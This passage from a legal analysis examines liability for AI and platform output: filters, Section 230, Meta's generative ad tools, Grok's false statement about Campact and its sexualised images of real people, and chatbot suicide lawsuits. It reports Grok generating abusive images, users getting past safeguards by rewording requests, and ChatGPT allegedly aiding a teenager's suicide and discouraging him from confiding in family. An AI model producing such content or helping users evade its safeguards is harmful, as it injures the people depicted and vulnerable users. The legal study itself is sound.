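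Judges have given filters some weight. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to keep infringing text from reaching them. The plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing text had reached users, and Alsup wrote that they would have had a different case if it had. In Britain, Getty Images dropped its claim over the output of Stability AI's image generator after Stability had blocked the relevant prompts.

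A developer may be liable even if its filter could not have caught everything. OpenAI lost the GEMA case although the judgment records that researchers have found no complete way to stop a model from producing memorised text or hallucinations, or to keep them from users. At the hearing in *Like Company*, Google's lawyer conceded that memorisation could not be ruled out entirely, as Hong reported for Courthouse News, but denied that Gemini had reproduced specific articles. Szpunar's standard of credible and effective measures would be easier to meet than one that required perfection. A filter that catches only exact copies might still fail it, because reworded text can contain recognisable expression from the original.

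### One sentence in three versions

Suppose the local newspaper had published this false accusation: "Behind the Alder Street Bakery's spotless counter, says a former employee, last week's cakes wait under fresh icing for their second debut." An AI answer could pass it on in several ways.

| Answer | Defamation | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation: the newspaper's sentence in quotation marks, with its name | Strongest argument that the words are someone else's | Copies the expression, but only one sentence of it |
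| Close paraphrase: "A former employee says old cakes sit under new icing behind the bakery's gleaming counter, awaiting another premiere." | Good argument for immunity in the United States, less certain in Germany | Still borrows the newspaper's imagery and structure, and an exact filter would miss it |
| Bare fact: "A former employee accuses the bakery of selling week-old cakes." | Much the same as the paraphrase, provided the answer keeps the former employee | Little or no risk, because it takes only the fact |

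Quotation marks do not protect an American operator that has no immunity. Removing the mention of the former employee from the bare statement of fact would increase the defamation risk without further reducing the copyright risk.

Many AI summaries closely paraphrase their sources. This is the least attractive choice, because it carries much of the copyright risk of a quotation without showing readers exactly what the newspaper wrote.

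The conflict between defamation and copyright law is smaller than it first appears, because one sentence can ruin a reputation, while copyright risk grows with the amount copied. An operator could quote only the accusation, name the newspaper and report the rest of the article as plain facts. Such a short quotation would support a good fair use argument in the United States, and might fall under the EU's exemption for very short extracts. This would not have helped OpenAI with GEMA's songs, because someone who asks for the lyrics of "Männer" wants Grönemeyer's words, not a summary.

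## Meta's advertising tools and TikTok's feed: editing, ranking and filtering

A filter that stops a chatbot from reciting song lyrics changes what the user reads without writing any of it. Online services were removing, reordering and lightly editing other people's material long before chatbots existed, and American courts have spent three decades deciding when this makes a service responsible for the result.

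### Prodigy's screening software and Section 230(c)(2)

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" message board accused the Long Island brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud over a stock offering. Both sued Prodigy for libel. The president pleaded guilty to securities fraud after the lawsuit had ended.

*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the New York ruling that prompted Congress to pass Section 230, turned on how Prodigy ran its bulletin boards. The company had guidelines for posts, board leaders who could delete them, and software that automatically screened every post for offensive language. It had also promoted itself as a family service and compared its editorial control to a newspaper's. The judge concluded that Prodigy had chosen to act as a publisher and was therefore liable as one. The software was a crude precursor of the output classifier. It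 could catch swear words but not an accusation of fraud, yet the judge counted it as evidence that Prodigy controlled what appeared.

Congress responded with two protections. Subsection (c)(1), the rule about information from another provider, protects a service that leaves someone's libel up, while subsection (c)(2) protects a service that takes material down. Subsection (c)(2) bars liability for voluntary, good-faith action to restrict material that the service considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", and for giving other people the tools to do the same. It does not cover posts that a filter misses, so a service sued over one of those posts still needs (c)(1).

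Services often rely on (c)(1) in removal cases too, because courts treat a removal as a publishing decision and (c)(1) has no good-faith condition. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), Jeremy Ryan, an NFT artist, sued after X suspended his accounts. He argued that X had forfeited its immunity by using generative AI for moderation. Judge William Orrick rejected this argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024), and Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that he found no authority for it. The AI had allegedly picked out accounts for suspension, and Ryan was not suing over anything it had written.

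### What Meta's tools allegedly added to the scams

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, learned in 2019 that Facebook advertisements were using his name and face to promote cryptocurrency and other fraudulent investments. He complained to the company repeatedly, published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg and sued in 2021. A California state court dismissed the case, mainly under Section 230, but in June 2024 a federal judge, Casey Pitts, allowed much of an amended version to proceed.

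Forrest alleged that the scammers supplied only basic material and that Meta's software determined how the finished advertisements looked. It could mix and match images, video and text, and it used generative AI to steer each advertisement towards versions that people were more likely to respond to. Pitts acknowledged that the complaint did not clearly explain how the tools worked, but allowed it to proceed because Meta, which has to prove its defence, could not yet show that the scammers alone had provided everything illegal. Goldman, in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, objects that other judges would have made Forrest specify what Meta had added. He has a point, because if a tool merely picks the most popular of three photographs that a scammer uploaded, the false endorsement was already complete.

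On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the same federal district considered more detailed allegations in *Bouck v. Meta*. The plaintiffs had bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a penny stock that scammers were promoting so that they could sell at its peak. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had led the plaintiffs to WhatsApp groups that recommended the shares. Some of the advertisements featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known strategist at Bank of America, and there were at least 86 variations of these, according to the complaint.

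The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints Seeborg's account of three Meta tools. Flexible Format selects among an advertiser's images and chooses the layout and placement. Dynamic Creative recombines the advertiser's pictures, text and audio into a different version for each viewer. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text, alter images and insert buttons, such as one for joining a WhatsApp group.

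The most telling evidence came from a Reuters journalist who tested Advantage+ Creative by requesting an advertisement that asked people whether they were interested in making 10 percent a week. The tool produced that line and some new ones, including "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the advertiser's inspiration but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". He denied Meta immunity at that stage because the investors had plausibly alleged that Meta wrote some of the fraudulent statements.

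The experiment fits the material contribution test well. The advertiser supplied the promise of 10 percent, and the tool added the claim that the system was proven, which in a real scam would be a second lie. A new background or a better layout adds no such claim. Seeborg did not separate the three tools, and he observed that in *Forrest* merely optimising an advertisement's appearance had been enough. That goes too far if the appearance has nothing to do with the fraud, because under *Roommates.com* an editor who tidies up a message keeps the immunity.

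*Bouck* also did not establish what happened in the actual advertisements. The Reuters test showed what the tool could do, but no court has found that any false sentence in those 86 variations came from Meta. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the judge had to accept the allegations as true and that the ruling does not bind other courts. Goldman offers one reading of the ruling, that Section 230 does not cover anything new a model writes. Seeborg's reasoning better supports a narrower reading, under which Section 230 still covers accurate paraphrase, because he emphasised that the new language was itself fraudulent.

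The investors overcame Section 230 but then lost the case as a result. A federal statute bars most class actions brought under state law over false statements in connection with nationally traded securities. Meta argued that if it had helped to write the advertisements, the lawsuit was about Meta's own false statements and the statute applied. Seeborg agreed in June, and in July another judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground. *Bouck* will therefore produce no evidence about who wrote which parts of the advertisements.

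*Forrest* still might, although in August 2026 Pitts found that Meta had failed to preserve data about how it optimised advertisements. He called this gross negligence but did not find that Meta had meant to do harm, according to an AFP report in The Standard. Where an advertisement's delivery data is incomplete, the court will infer that people saw it with every change the system had prepared. Pitts reasoned that any reasonable social media company would know that such records were central to Section 230. Any operator whose software rewrites what customers submit likewise cannot show that the changes were harmless without a log of them.

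### The companion case about amplification

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, a separate case decided on the same day as *Bouck*, the same judge reached the opposite result on immunity. John Suddeth and other financial professionals sued because scammers had used their identities to sell a different Chinese stock, Pheton Holdings. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that the scammers alone created the advertisements. They argued that Meta had nonetheless "developed" the false message by using its algorithms to show it to more people.

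Seeborg held that this described mere facilitation. The scammers had chosen to steal the advisers' likenesses and fake their endorsements, and Meta's targeting tools were neutral as to the content they delivered. The advisers also invoked the exception for intellectual property, but he held that it covers only established federal rights such as copyrights and trademarks, not the advisers' false endorsement claim.

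Nothing in the order suggests that the Pheton scammers lacked access to Advantage+ Creative. The two cases came out differently because the lawyers in only one of them alleged that Meta had written part of the fraud. Suddeth and a fellow adviser later dropped their claims about the advertisements and now rely on what the impostors wrote in WhatsApp groups. Seeborg heard arguments on that version of the case in August, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026).

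### If the feed is TikTok's own expression

Seeborg treated the ordering of content as neutral, but platforms have argued that it is speech when governments try to regulate it. They made this argument against 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts, and the Supreme Court largely agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it decides which third-party posts to display and how, as Facebook does in its News Feed. She left aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards, and did not discuss Section 230.

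Eight weeks later, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours, used *Moody* against a platform. Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's For You Page, a personalised feed, showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. A trial judge dismissed her mother's lawsuit, citing Section 230, but the appeals court revived much of it in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). The court reasoned that Section 230 protects a service only from claims about information provided by someone else, and that under *Moody*, a feed that a platform curates through its own algorithm is the platform's own expression. It concluded that TikTok's recommendation was first-party speech and that the immunity did not apply. In a footnote, the court added that TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's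 content if Nylah had found the video through a search.

The last step of this argument is weak. Someone who compiles an anthology expresses a view by choosing the poems, but has not written any of them. TikTok's selection conveyed at most that Nylah might like the video, while the dangerous example in it was still the uploader's. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, makes a similar objection and accuses the judges of confusing two areas of law. The argument also conflicts with Section 230 itself, which prevents courts from treating a service as a *publisher*, because choosing material is most of what a publisher does. If choosing made the material the service's own, the immunity would no longer cover the activity that led a court to treat Prodigy as a publisher. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear a case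 from Nevada, adds that Congress expressly extended the protection to providers of tools that filter, choose and organise content.

*Anderson* appeals to people because the platforms seem to take inconsistent positions. They call the feed their own speech when a state wants to regulate it, but other people's speech when they are sued over a child's death. These positions are compatible if the first is about the selection of videos and the second is about the videos themselves. They are harder to reconcile when a plaintiff challenges the selection itself, such as the decision to show a choking video to a ten-year-old who had not looked for it. A ruling limited to that decision would have been easier to defend than one covering curated recommendations in general.

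Several courts have declined to follow *Anderson*. In *Castronuova v. Meta* (2025), a case about suspended accounts, a federal court in California held in a footnote that an editorial decision can be both protected expression and immune publication. Goldman, in *Facebook and Twitter Defeat Account Termination Lawsuit*, reads the footnote as implicitly rejecting the Third Circuit's view. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court also ruled for the platforms in lawsuits over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The case has since gone to the state's highest court, where the Knight Institute filed a brief in July, described in its *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

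Support for a narrower immunity is growing. In April 2026, in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees, who alleged that Facebook's design had encouraged incitement against them in Myanmar. But two of the three judges, Nelson and Berzon (2026), wrote separately to question how broadly their court reads Section 230. According to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, Nelson asks whether an algorithm performs traditional publishing and distribution, and would protect some algorithms that Berzon would not.

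In the Nevada case, the state's supreme court held that features such as endless scrolling fall outside Section 230 because they are Meta's own design, and outside the First Amendment because they are not expressive enough. Meta's petition argues that both conclusions are wrong and that they "cannot" both be right. But they could both be right, because a company can be responsible for a feature that contains nobody else's information and also expresses nothing.

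Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to suspend a California law restricting the feeds that platforms personalise for minors. PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* describes a distinction between applying content standards, which exclude some posts, and ranking the posts that remain. Meta's ranking models predict whether a user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combine the predictions into one score. If ranking by predicted engagement is not expression, *Moody* would not make the ranking TikTok's speech, and *Anderson* would lose its premise. A platform that loses its constitutional argument over such a feed would therefore have a better argument under Section 230.

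### An output classifier on the operator's own model

In all these cases the service started with another person's post, video or advertisement. With a chatbot there is often no such person. Suppose the operator of the AI search assistant runs a classifier that blocks nine false accusations but lets through a tenth, the sentence about rodents at the Alder Street Bakery. The filter would show that the operator had taken on a publisher's role, under the reasoning in *Stratton Oakmont*. But the bakery does not need the filter to connect the operator with the sentence, because the operator's system composed it.

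The filter does not give the operator immunity either. Subsection (c)(1) applies only to information from another information content provider, and blocking nine of the model's sentences does not mean that someone else provided the tenth. Subsection (c)(2) covers the decision to block, but the bakery is suing over the sentence that appeared. Filtering a model's unsupported statements therefore does not affect whether the operator is immune, because those statements had no third-party speaker.

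Subsection (c)(2) might still protect the provider against a different plaintiff, such as a novelist who pays for a writing assistant and sues because its classifier keeps blocking her murder scenes. Starbuck's lawyer, Baughman, would limit the provision to other people's content, but it refers to "material" without requiring that it come from someone else.

The argument about the missing speaker does not hold for an answer that quotes a web page. The operator may then have immunity under (c)(1), and filtering alone does not forfeit it. The operator can safely block the whole answer but may lose immunity by cutting part of it. Suppose a newspaper wrote that an employee had accused the bakery's owner of assault, and that the employee later admitted inventing the story after threatening to kill her. If a violence filter removes only the second statement because it mentions the threat, the reader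 sees only the accusation. The operator has then acted much like the editor who deletes the word "not".

A filter can also affect fault, even when it does not affect immunity. In *Bouck*, the investors had to show that Meta knew of the fraud. Seeborg thought the advertisements were so absurd that if they had passed Meta's review, a jury could infer actual knowledge. Meta replied that the review was largely automated, a response he called "confounding" because Meta had chosen to automate it. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that this penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none, the same problem Prodigy faced. She is right where content has merely passed a routine check. A classifier that scores the bakery sentence as free of violence does not give anyone at the company knowledge that the sentence is false. It would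 be different if a fact-checking program had flagged the sentence and the operator had set the system to display it anyway.

### Rewriting a draft instead of blocking it

Suppose a review site offers an AI tool that improves customers' drafts, and a customer writes, "The Alder Street Bakery sold me a stale loaf." This time there is a third-party speaker, and the site would be immune if it posted the draft as written, even if the story were false. Correcting the spelling wouldn't threaten that immunity, but changing the claim could. "The Alder Street Bakery sells stale bread" alleges a habit rather than a single sale, and "passes off old bread as fresh" adds an accusation of deceit that the customer never made. For those additions, the site would be in Meta's position in *Bouck*, except that the third party here is an honest customer rather than a scammer.

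Rewriting can also work more like blocking. If another customer writes that the owner "is a thief who kept my deposit" and the tool cuts this to "kept my deposit", the site has made the review less damaging. If the owner actually returned the deposit, the remaining false claim is still the customer's, and the site has contributed nothing to it.

A customer who approves the new text becomes responsible for it too, but the site remains responsible for what its tool added. Approval gives the customer a chance to notice the addition. But Dynamic Creative assembles a version of the ad for each viewer, so an advertiser may never see most of the versions that go out.

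An operator could reduce the risk by checking each rewrite against the customer's draft, much as a support check compares an answer with its sources, and flagging any claim the customer did not make. That might not be enough in Germany, as the hospital-rating case shows. But a tool that leaves the final decision to the customer would at least avoid the mistake of the operator in that case, who edited a review without asking its author.

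## Grok on X: a company account and images made on request

When a user mentions @grok in a post on the social network X, the chatbot Grok replies publicly from the @grok account. The user does not approve the reply first, whereas a review site can let customers approve an AI tool's text before it appears under their names. Grok's developer is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. In 2025 a German court held xAI responsible for a false sentence posted from the @grok account. A few months later Grok was altering photographs of real people at users' request, and xAI could argue much more plausibly that the user was the author.

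### A false sentence on the @grok account

On 6 August 2025, the @grok account answered a German user with a list of institutions it described as heavily dependent on state funding. One entry read, in translation, "Campact: high share from federal funds; politically active." Campact is a campaigning association funded by private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. It applied for a preliminary injunction, and on 23 September the regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg (2025)).

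The court decided without a hearing and gave its reasons in nine short paragraphs. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that it was probably true. The company had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on the facts, so the court treated the claim as untrue.

In two sentences on attribution, the court held that xAI was responsible for the AI's statements because it operated the account, and that it had "in any event" adopted them by presenting them there. In the hospital-rating case, the Federal Court of Justice had found adoption because the site's operator had read and edited a patient's review. Nobody at xAI appears to have read Grok's reply before it was posted. But readers on X see who is posting from the name above the post, and here that was the name of xAI's own product, so the company could hardly expect them to attribute the words to someone else.

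Adoption is still an odd label for this, because a company can only adopt someone else's statement, and the court did not name anyone else who had made this one. It did not discuss what the user had asked, and Grok's reply credited only "Tagesschau, Bundestag reports", without identifying a particular report. The court's words "in any event" suggest that the judges thought the statement might have been xAI's own from the start and saw no need to decide whether it was.

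The court also held that AI authorship made no difference, because it saw no reason to think that X users stop reading a post as a factual claim when software wrote it. It reasoned that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok describes them as fact-based. This self-description hurt xAI's case, whereas OpenAI's warnings had helped it in *Walters*. Courts should usually distrust what a chatbot writes about itself, such as Gemini's figure for how many users had received false information about Robby Starbuck. But the Hamburg court used Grok's description only to show what readers had been told, so its accuracy didn't matter.

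Other courts have reason to be cautious about the order because it is interim, xAI did not contest the facts, and the court did not mention the hosting exemption in its reasons. heise online notes that only a judgment in the main proceedings could set a precedent.

### What xAI and X restricted, and when

The image dispute began in late December 2025, when X users gained a tool for editing pictures posted on the platform. The ability already existed in xAI's earlier image app, but that app was separate from X and made it somewhat harder to use real photographs, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), a judgment of the Amsterdam district court, says a user could ask @grok for an image or select "Edit image with Grok" on any picture on X, and could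 publish a result from the Grok app by clicking "Share on X".

The judgment also supplies most of the dates. The entries for 4 and 20 January rest on what the companies told the court.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 29 December 2025 | X users learn that they can edit images on the platform with Grok |
| About 4 January 2026 | xAI strengthens its safeguards against sexualised images of children, including filters that reject certain requests |
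| About 9 January | Only paying users can still generate images |
| 14 January | X announces measures to stop the @grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing |
| 16 January | *The Guardian* reports that it could still make such videos from photographs of clothed women and post them on X |
| 20 January | xAI strengthens its safeguards for real people worldwide |
| 9 March | A Dutch organisation makes a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person |

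The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the first 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is a firmer claim than an estimate based on how images appear can support. The number of images would still be enormous if the estimate were several times too high.

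The paywall of 9 January reduced the number of people who could request images and made them easier to identify, but did not by itself change what Grok would produce for them. A filter on requests does change that, though users can try other wording. A classifier that examines the finished picture can detect nudity however the user phrased the request, but it cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. For uploaded photographs of real people, the safest design is therefore probably to refuse this kind of edit, which would also block some edits that the person pictured wanted.

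Offlimits, the Dutch centre against online sexual abuse listed in the table, sued xAI and two X companies. Both sides told the Amsterdam court that they wanted to prevent such images, so the dispute was mainly about whether the safeguards worked. The companies said the January measures had made it impossible to generate sexual images of children, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100 percent compliance. The court noted that these statements were contradictory. It also saw no reason why the measures apparently did not cover the standalone app. The video of 9 March, made three days before the hearing, was better evidence than either side's description of the software.

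On 26 March the court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexualised images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaches those bans. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

For depictions of real people, Offlimits relied on data protection law. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and the companies did not dispute that making the video involved processing it. In its European privacy policy, xAI described itself as the party responsible for processing the data of people in the Netherlands. Relying on data protection law avoids much of the argument about authorship, because xAI's system processes the photograph even when the user has chosen the person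 and the edit.

### The user's share of the image

American plaintiffs cannot avoid that argument so easily, because immunity under Section 230 depends on who provided the information. xAI can more plausibly attribute the content to the user than OpenAI or Google could in the defamation cases. Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received an accusation he had not requested against his friend. Someone who tells Grok to undress the woman in a photograph has chosen both the victim and the act, and Grok produces the image he requested.

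The company has taken this position in court. In July 2026 it brought its first lawsuit of this kind against a user, a South Carolina man it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). X's safety team said in November that users had deliberately got around its safeguards. Using the terms of *Roommates.com*, a lawyer for xAI could argue that the user is the other information content provider and that Grok is a neutral tool that carries out instructions, much as a search engine does when someone searches for a "white roommate".

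Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She alleges that Grok altered photographs of her, including some from her childhood, and that xAI did not remove the results when she asked (Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). On Section 230, she argues in her complaint, as quoted by The Verge, that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation."

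That answer is persuasive. The original photograph is usually innocent, and often the victim posted it herself. The request may be no more than "Remove her clothes", an instruction that plaintiffs in another case quote. From these, the model creates a sexual image of her, including everything that makes it abusive. It is hard to think of a more direct contribution under the material contribution test. Grok produces a new picture, whereas a search for a "white roommate" returns listings that other people have already written.

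The user is probably responsible as well. Section 230 allows for more than one content provider, so xAI can be right that the man it sued is responsible and still have no immunity itself. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) finds the combination of lawsuits ironic, but they are legally compatible.

Users also contribute to the images in different degrees. If someone uploads a finished explicit image and asks Grok only to brighten it, the abusive content is the user's, and xAI's part looks like that of an editor who corrects the spelling. If someone asks Grok to show a person in summer clothes and it produces something sexual, the user chose the person, but Grok added the sexual content. Most of the reported requests fall between these examples, because the user specifies the sexual content and Grok depicts it.

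xAI's own instructions to Grok could also count against it. Lieff Cabraser, the law firm behind a class action for minors, alleges that xAI's system prompt told Grok to assume "good intent" when users wrote "teenage" or "girl", and that xAI marketed a "Spicy Mode" (*LCHB files class action obo minor victims* (2026)). If the plaintiffs prove this, xAI will find it difficult to call Grok neutral, because a standing instruction would have resolved doubtful requests in the user's favour. That instruction would be similar to Roommate's compulsory menus, though less rigid.

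No American court appears to have ruled on Section 230 in the Grok image cases by early December 2026. In January, Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, doubted that the controversy would make courts decide whether a model is a creator or a host, and so far that doubt looks justified. A proposed class action in California has dealt with procedure. xAI wants Judge Casey Pitts, who is also hearing *Forrest v. Meta*, to send the case to Texas under X's terms of use and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs say xAI has not shown that they agreed to those terms. Pitts has let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms.

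State and city governments have brought claims that depend less on who made the images. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under consumer protection laws, alleging that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) had already relied on a local consumer protection ordinance in March. A company's assurances about its own product are plainly its own words, so Section 230 should be little help against this part of the claims. But a court could penalise a misleading assurance without deciding who is responsible for the images. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. xAI would have more reason to raise Section 230 against that claim.

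### Regulators look at the service

Britain's Online Safety Act places its main duties on services where users encounter each other's content, so it treats Grok on X differently from the standalone Grok service. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January but not into xAI. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that images a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally outside the Act, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users. Pornographic images require age checks. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images, even though it could produce the same images as Grok on X.

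Other British rules cover some of the gap. The data protection regulator is investigating both X and xAI, including how they developed Grok. Since 6 February it has also been illegal to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, so a user can break the law by typing the prompt.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content and makes no findings yet. Meanwhile, X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

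The EU investigation also concerns X's conduct as a platform. On 26 January the Commission began examining whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, and whether it should have submitted a special risk report beforehand (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). These duties apply even to risks from material that users create, so X would gain little by proving that users were the authors. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that X should have covered it, either as part of its service or as a related system. The Commission had announced no outcome by early December.

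A newer EU rule applies to the AI system directly. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban came too late to apply to last winter's images. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported in May that the agreed ban covers both systems built for this purpose and systems that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent it. Under the second part, a general chatbot's operator cannot simply answer that the user chose the image, because the measures are meant to stop users from making such images.

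### The same output in a private chat, on @grok and in a repost

Campact found out about Grok's sentence about it because the exchange was publicly accessible on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. The association would probably never have known if Grok had written the sentence in a private chat. Under American law, a single reader can be enough for a claim, but the damage may then be close to nothing, as it was for Mark Walters. The Hamburg court's point about presentation on the account would not apply to a private chat, but a German plaintiff could argue that the sentence was xAI's own from the start, a question that court left open.

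Keeping a generated image private does not prevent injury to the person depicted. One plaintiff in the California class action is not alleged to use X. She alleges that her father used Grok to make sexualised images from pictures of her as a minor, and the images never appeared on X. Her claim therefore has to rest on what xAI's system made for him.

xAI can blame the fewest other people when @grok posts an image in a public reply. The South Carolina woman who leads the class action posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January and discovered the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*). The person who asked for the image had published only the request, while Grok made the picture and posted it under its own name.

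X has a different argument about the same reply. Because X Corp. and xAI are separate legal entities, X could claim that it only hosted information from "another" content provider, xAI. That fits the words of Section 230, but it would leave xAI exposed to the plaintiffs' claims. The plaintiffs would answer that X had built Grok into its own service and could not treat it as an outside user. Vergnolle's analysis of how the two are connected would support them, although it concerns European law.

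When a user saves an image from a private chat and posts it under his own name, X is much more like an ordinary host. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that British law treats the posted image as user-generated content, as if a person had made it. X could use its normal defences for the post, which are Section 230 in the United States and the hosting exemption in the EU. xAI's position changes less, because the repost makes the user responsible too but doesn't change who made the image.

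The repost matters more if the user changes something. A user who shares a screenshot of Grok's answer but crops out a sentence calling the claim unconfirmed makes the answer more damaging and is responsible for the added harm. If he posts the complete answer, he has at most widened its audience. xAI would have a weak argument that it never chose to make the output public if he posted it through a "Share on X" button that Grok provided for that purpose.

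## Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI: filters as product design and as evidence

In chatbot suicide cases, the person harmed is the user, whereas the Grok images harmed people other than the users who requested them. Often nobody else saw the conversation before the death. The families suing over these deaths mainly argue that the company released a badly designed product. Refusals and output classifiers are part of that design, and their records can become evidence for either side.

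### Garcia: defects in the app, not ideas in the chat

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, started using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, and died by suicide in February 2024. The app lets users talk to chatbots that play characters, in his case from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. She alleged that the app manipulated users with chatbots that passed themselves off as real people, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

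Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case under the First Amendment. Courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades, as the free-speech group FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and the company argued that chatbots should be treated the same way. On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the case proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida). She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that comparing chatbots with protected media was not enough without explaining how the two were alike.

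Conway left open whether a language model's output is speech, though Hong reported her decision as a ruling that it is not. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to the Free Speech Center. FIRE calls her analysis cursory, with some justification. A law forbidding chatbots to discuss abortion would raise a free speech problem for the people asking, whoever counts as the author. But the users' right to receive answers does not settle whether a company may offer the app to children without checking their age.

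Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in its motion. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman remarks that if the defendants were not claiming to be the publishers either, their role under the First Amendment is unclear. They had a reason to be vague, because a company that calls a chatbot's output its own protected expression has more or less conceded that no other information content provider supplied it.

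The product claims raised a different difficulty because courts developed strict product liability for physical goods. The doctrine makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the doctrine to a mushroom guide whose readers had fallen seriously ill after relying on it, because the ideas in a book are not a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have also typically treated software as a service.

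Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects. She allowed the claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive practices to proceed, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google for its alleged part in developing the technology.

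This division works well for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any chats, but less well for a missing refusal. A rule that stops a chatbot from discussing suicide is a design choice, but it affects only which ideas the chatbot expresses. A plaintiff can therefore describe the missing refusal as a defect in the app, and the company can describe the same claim as an objection to the chatbot's words.

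No appeals court reviewed the reasoning. Conway refused in July 2025 to allow an early appeal, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms.

### Raine: the refusal rules

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. It also alleges that ChatGPT answered practical questions about suicide, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a farewell note. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

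Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's written rules for the model, which since May 2024 have been called the Model Spec.

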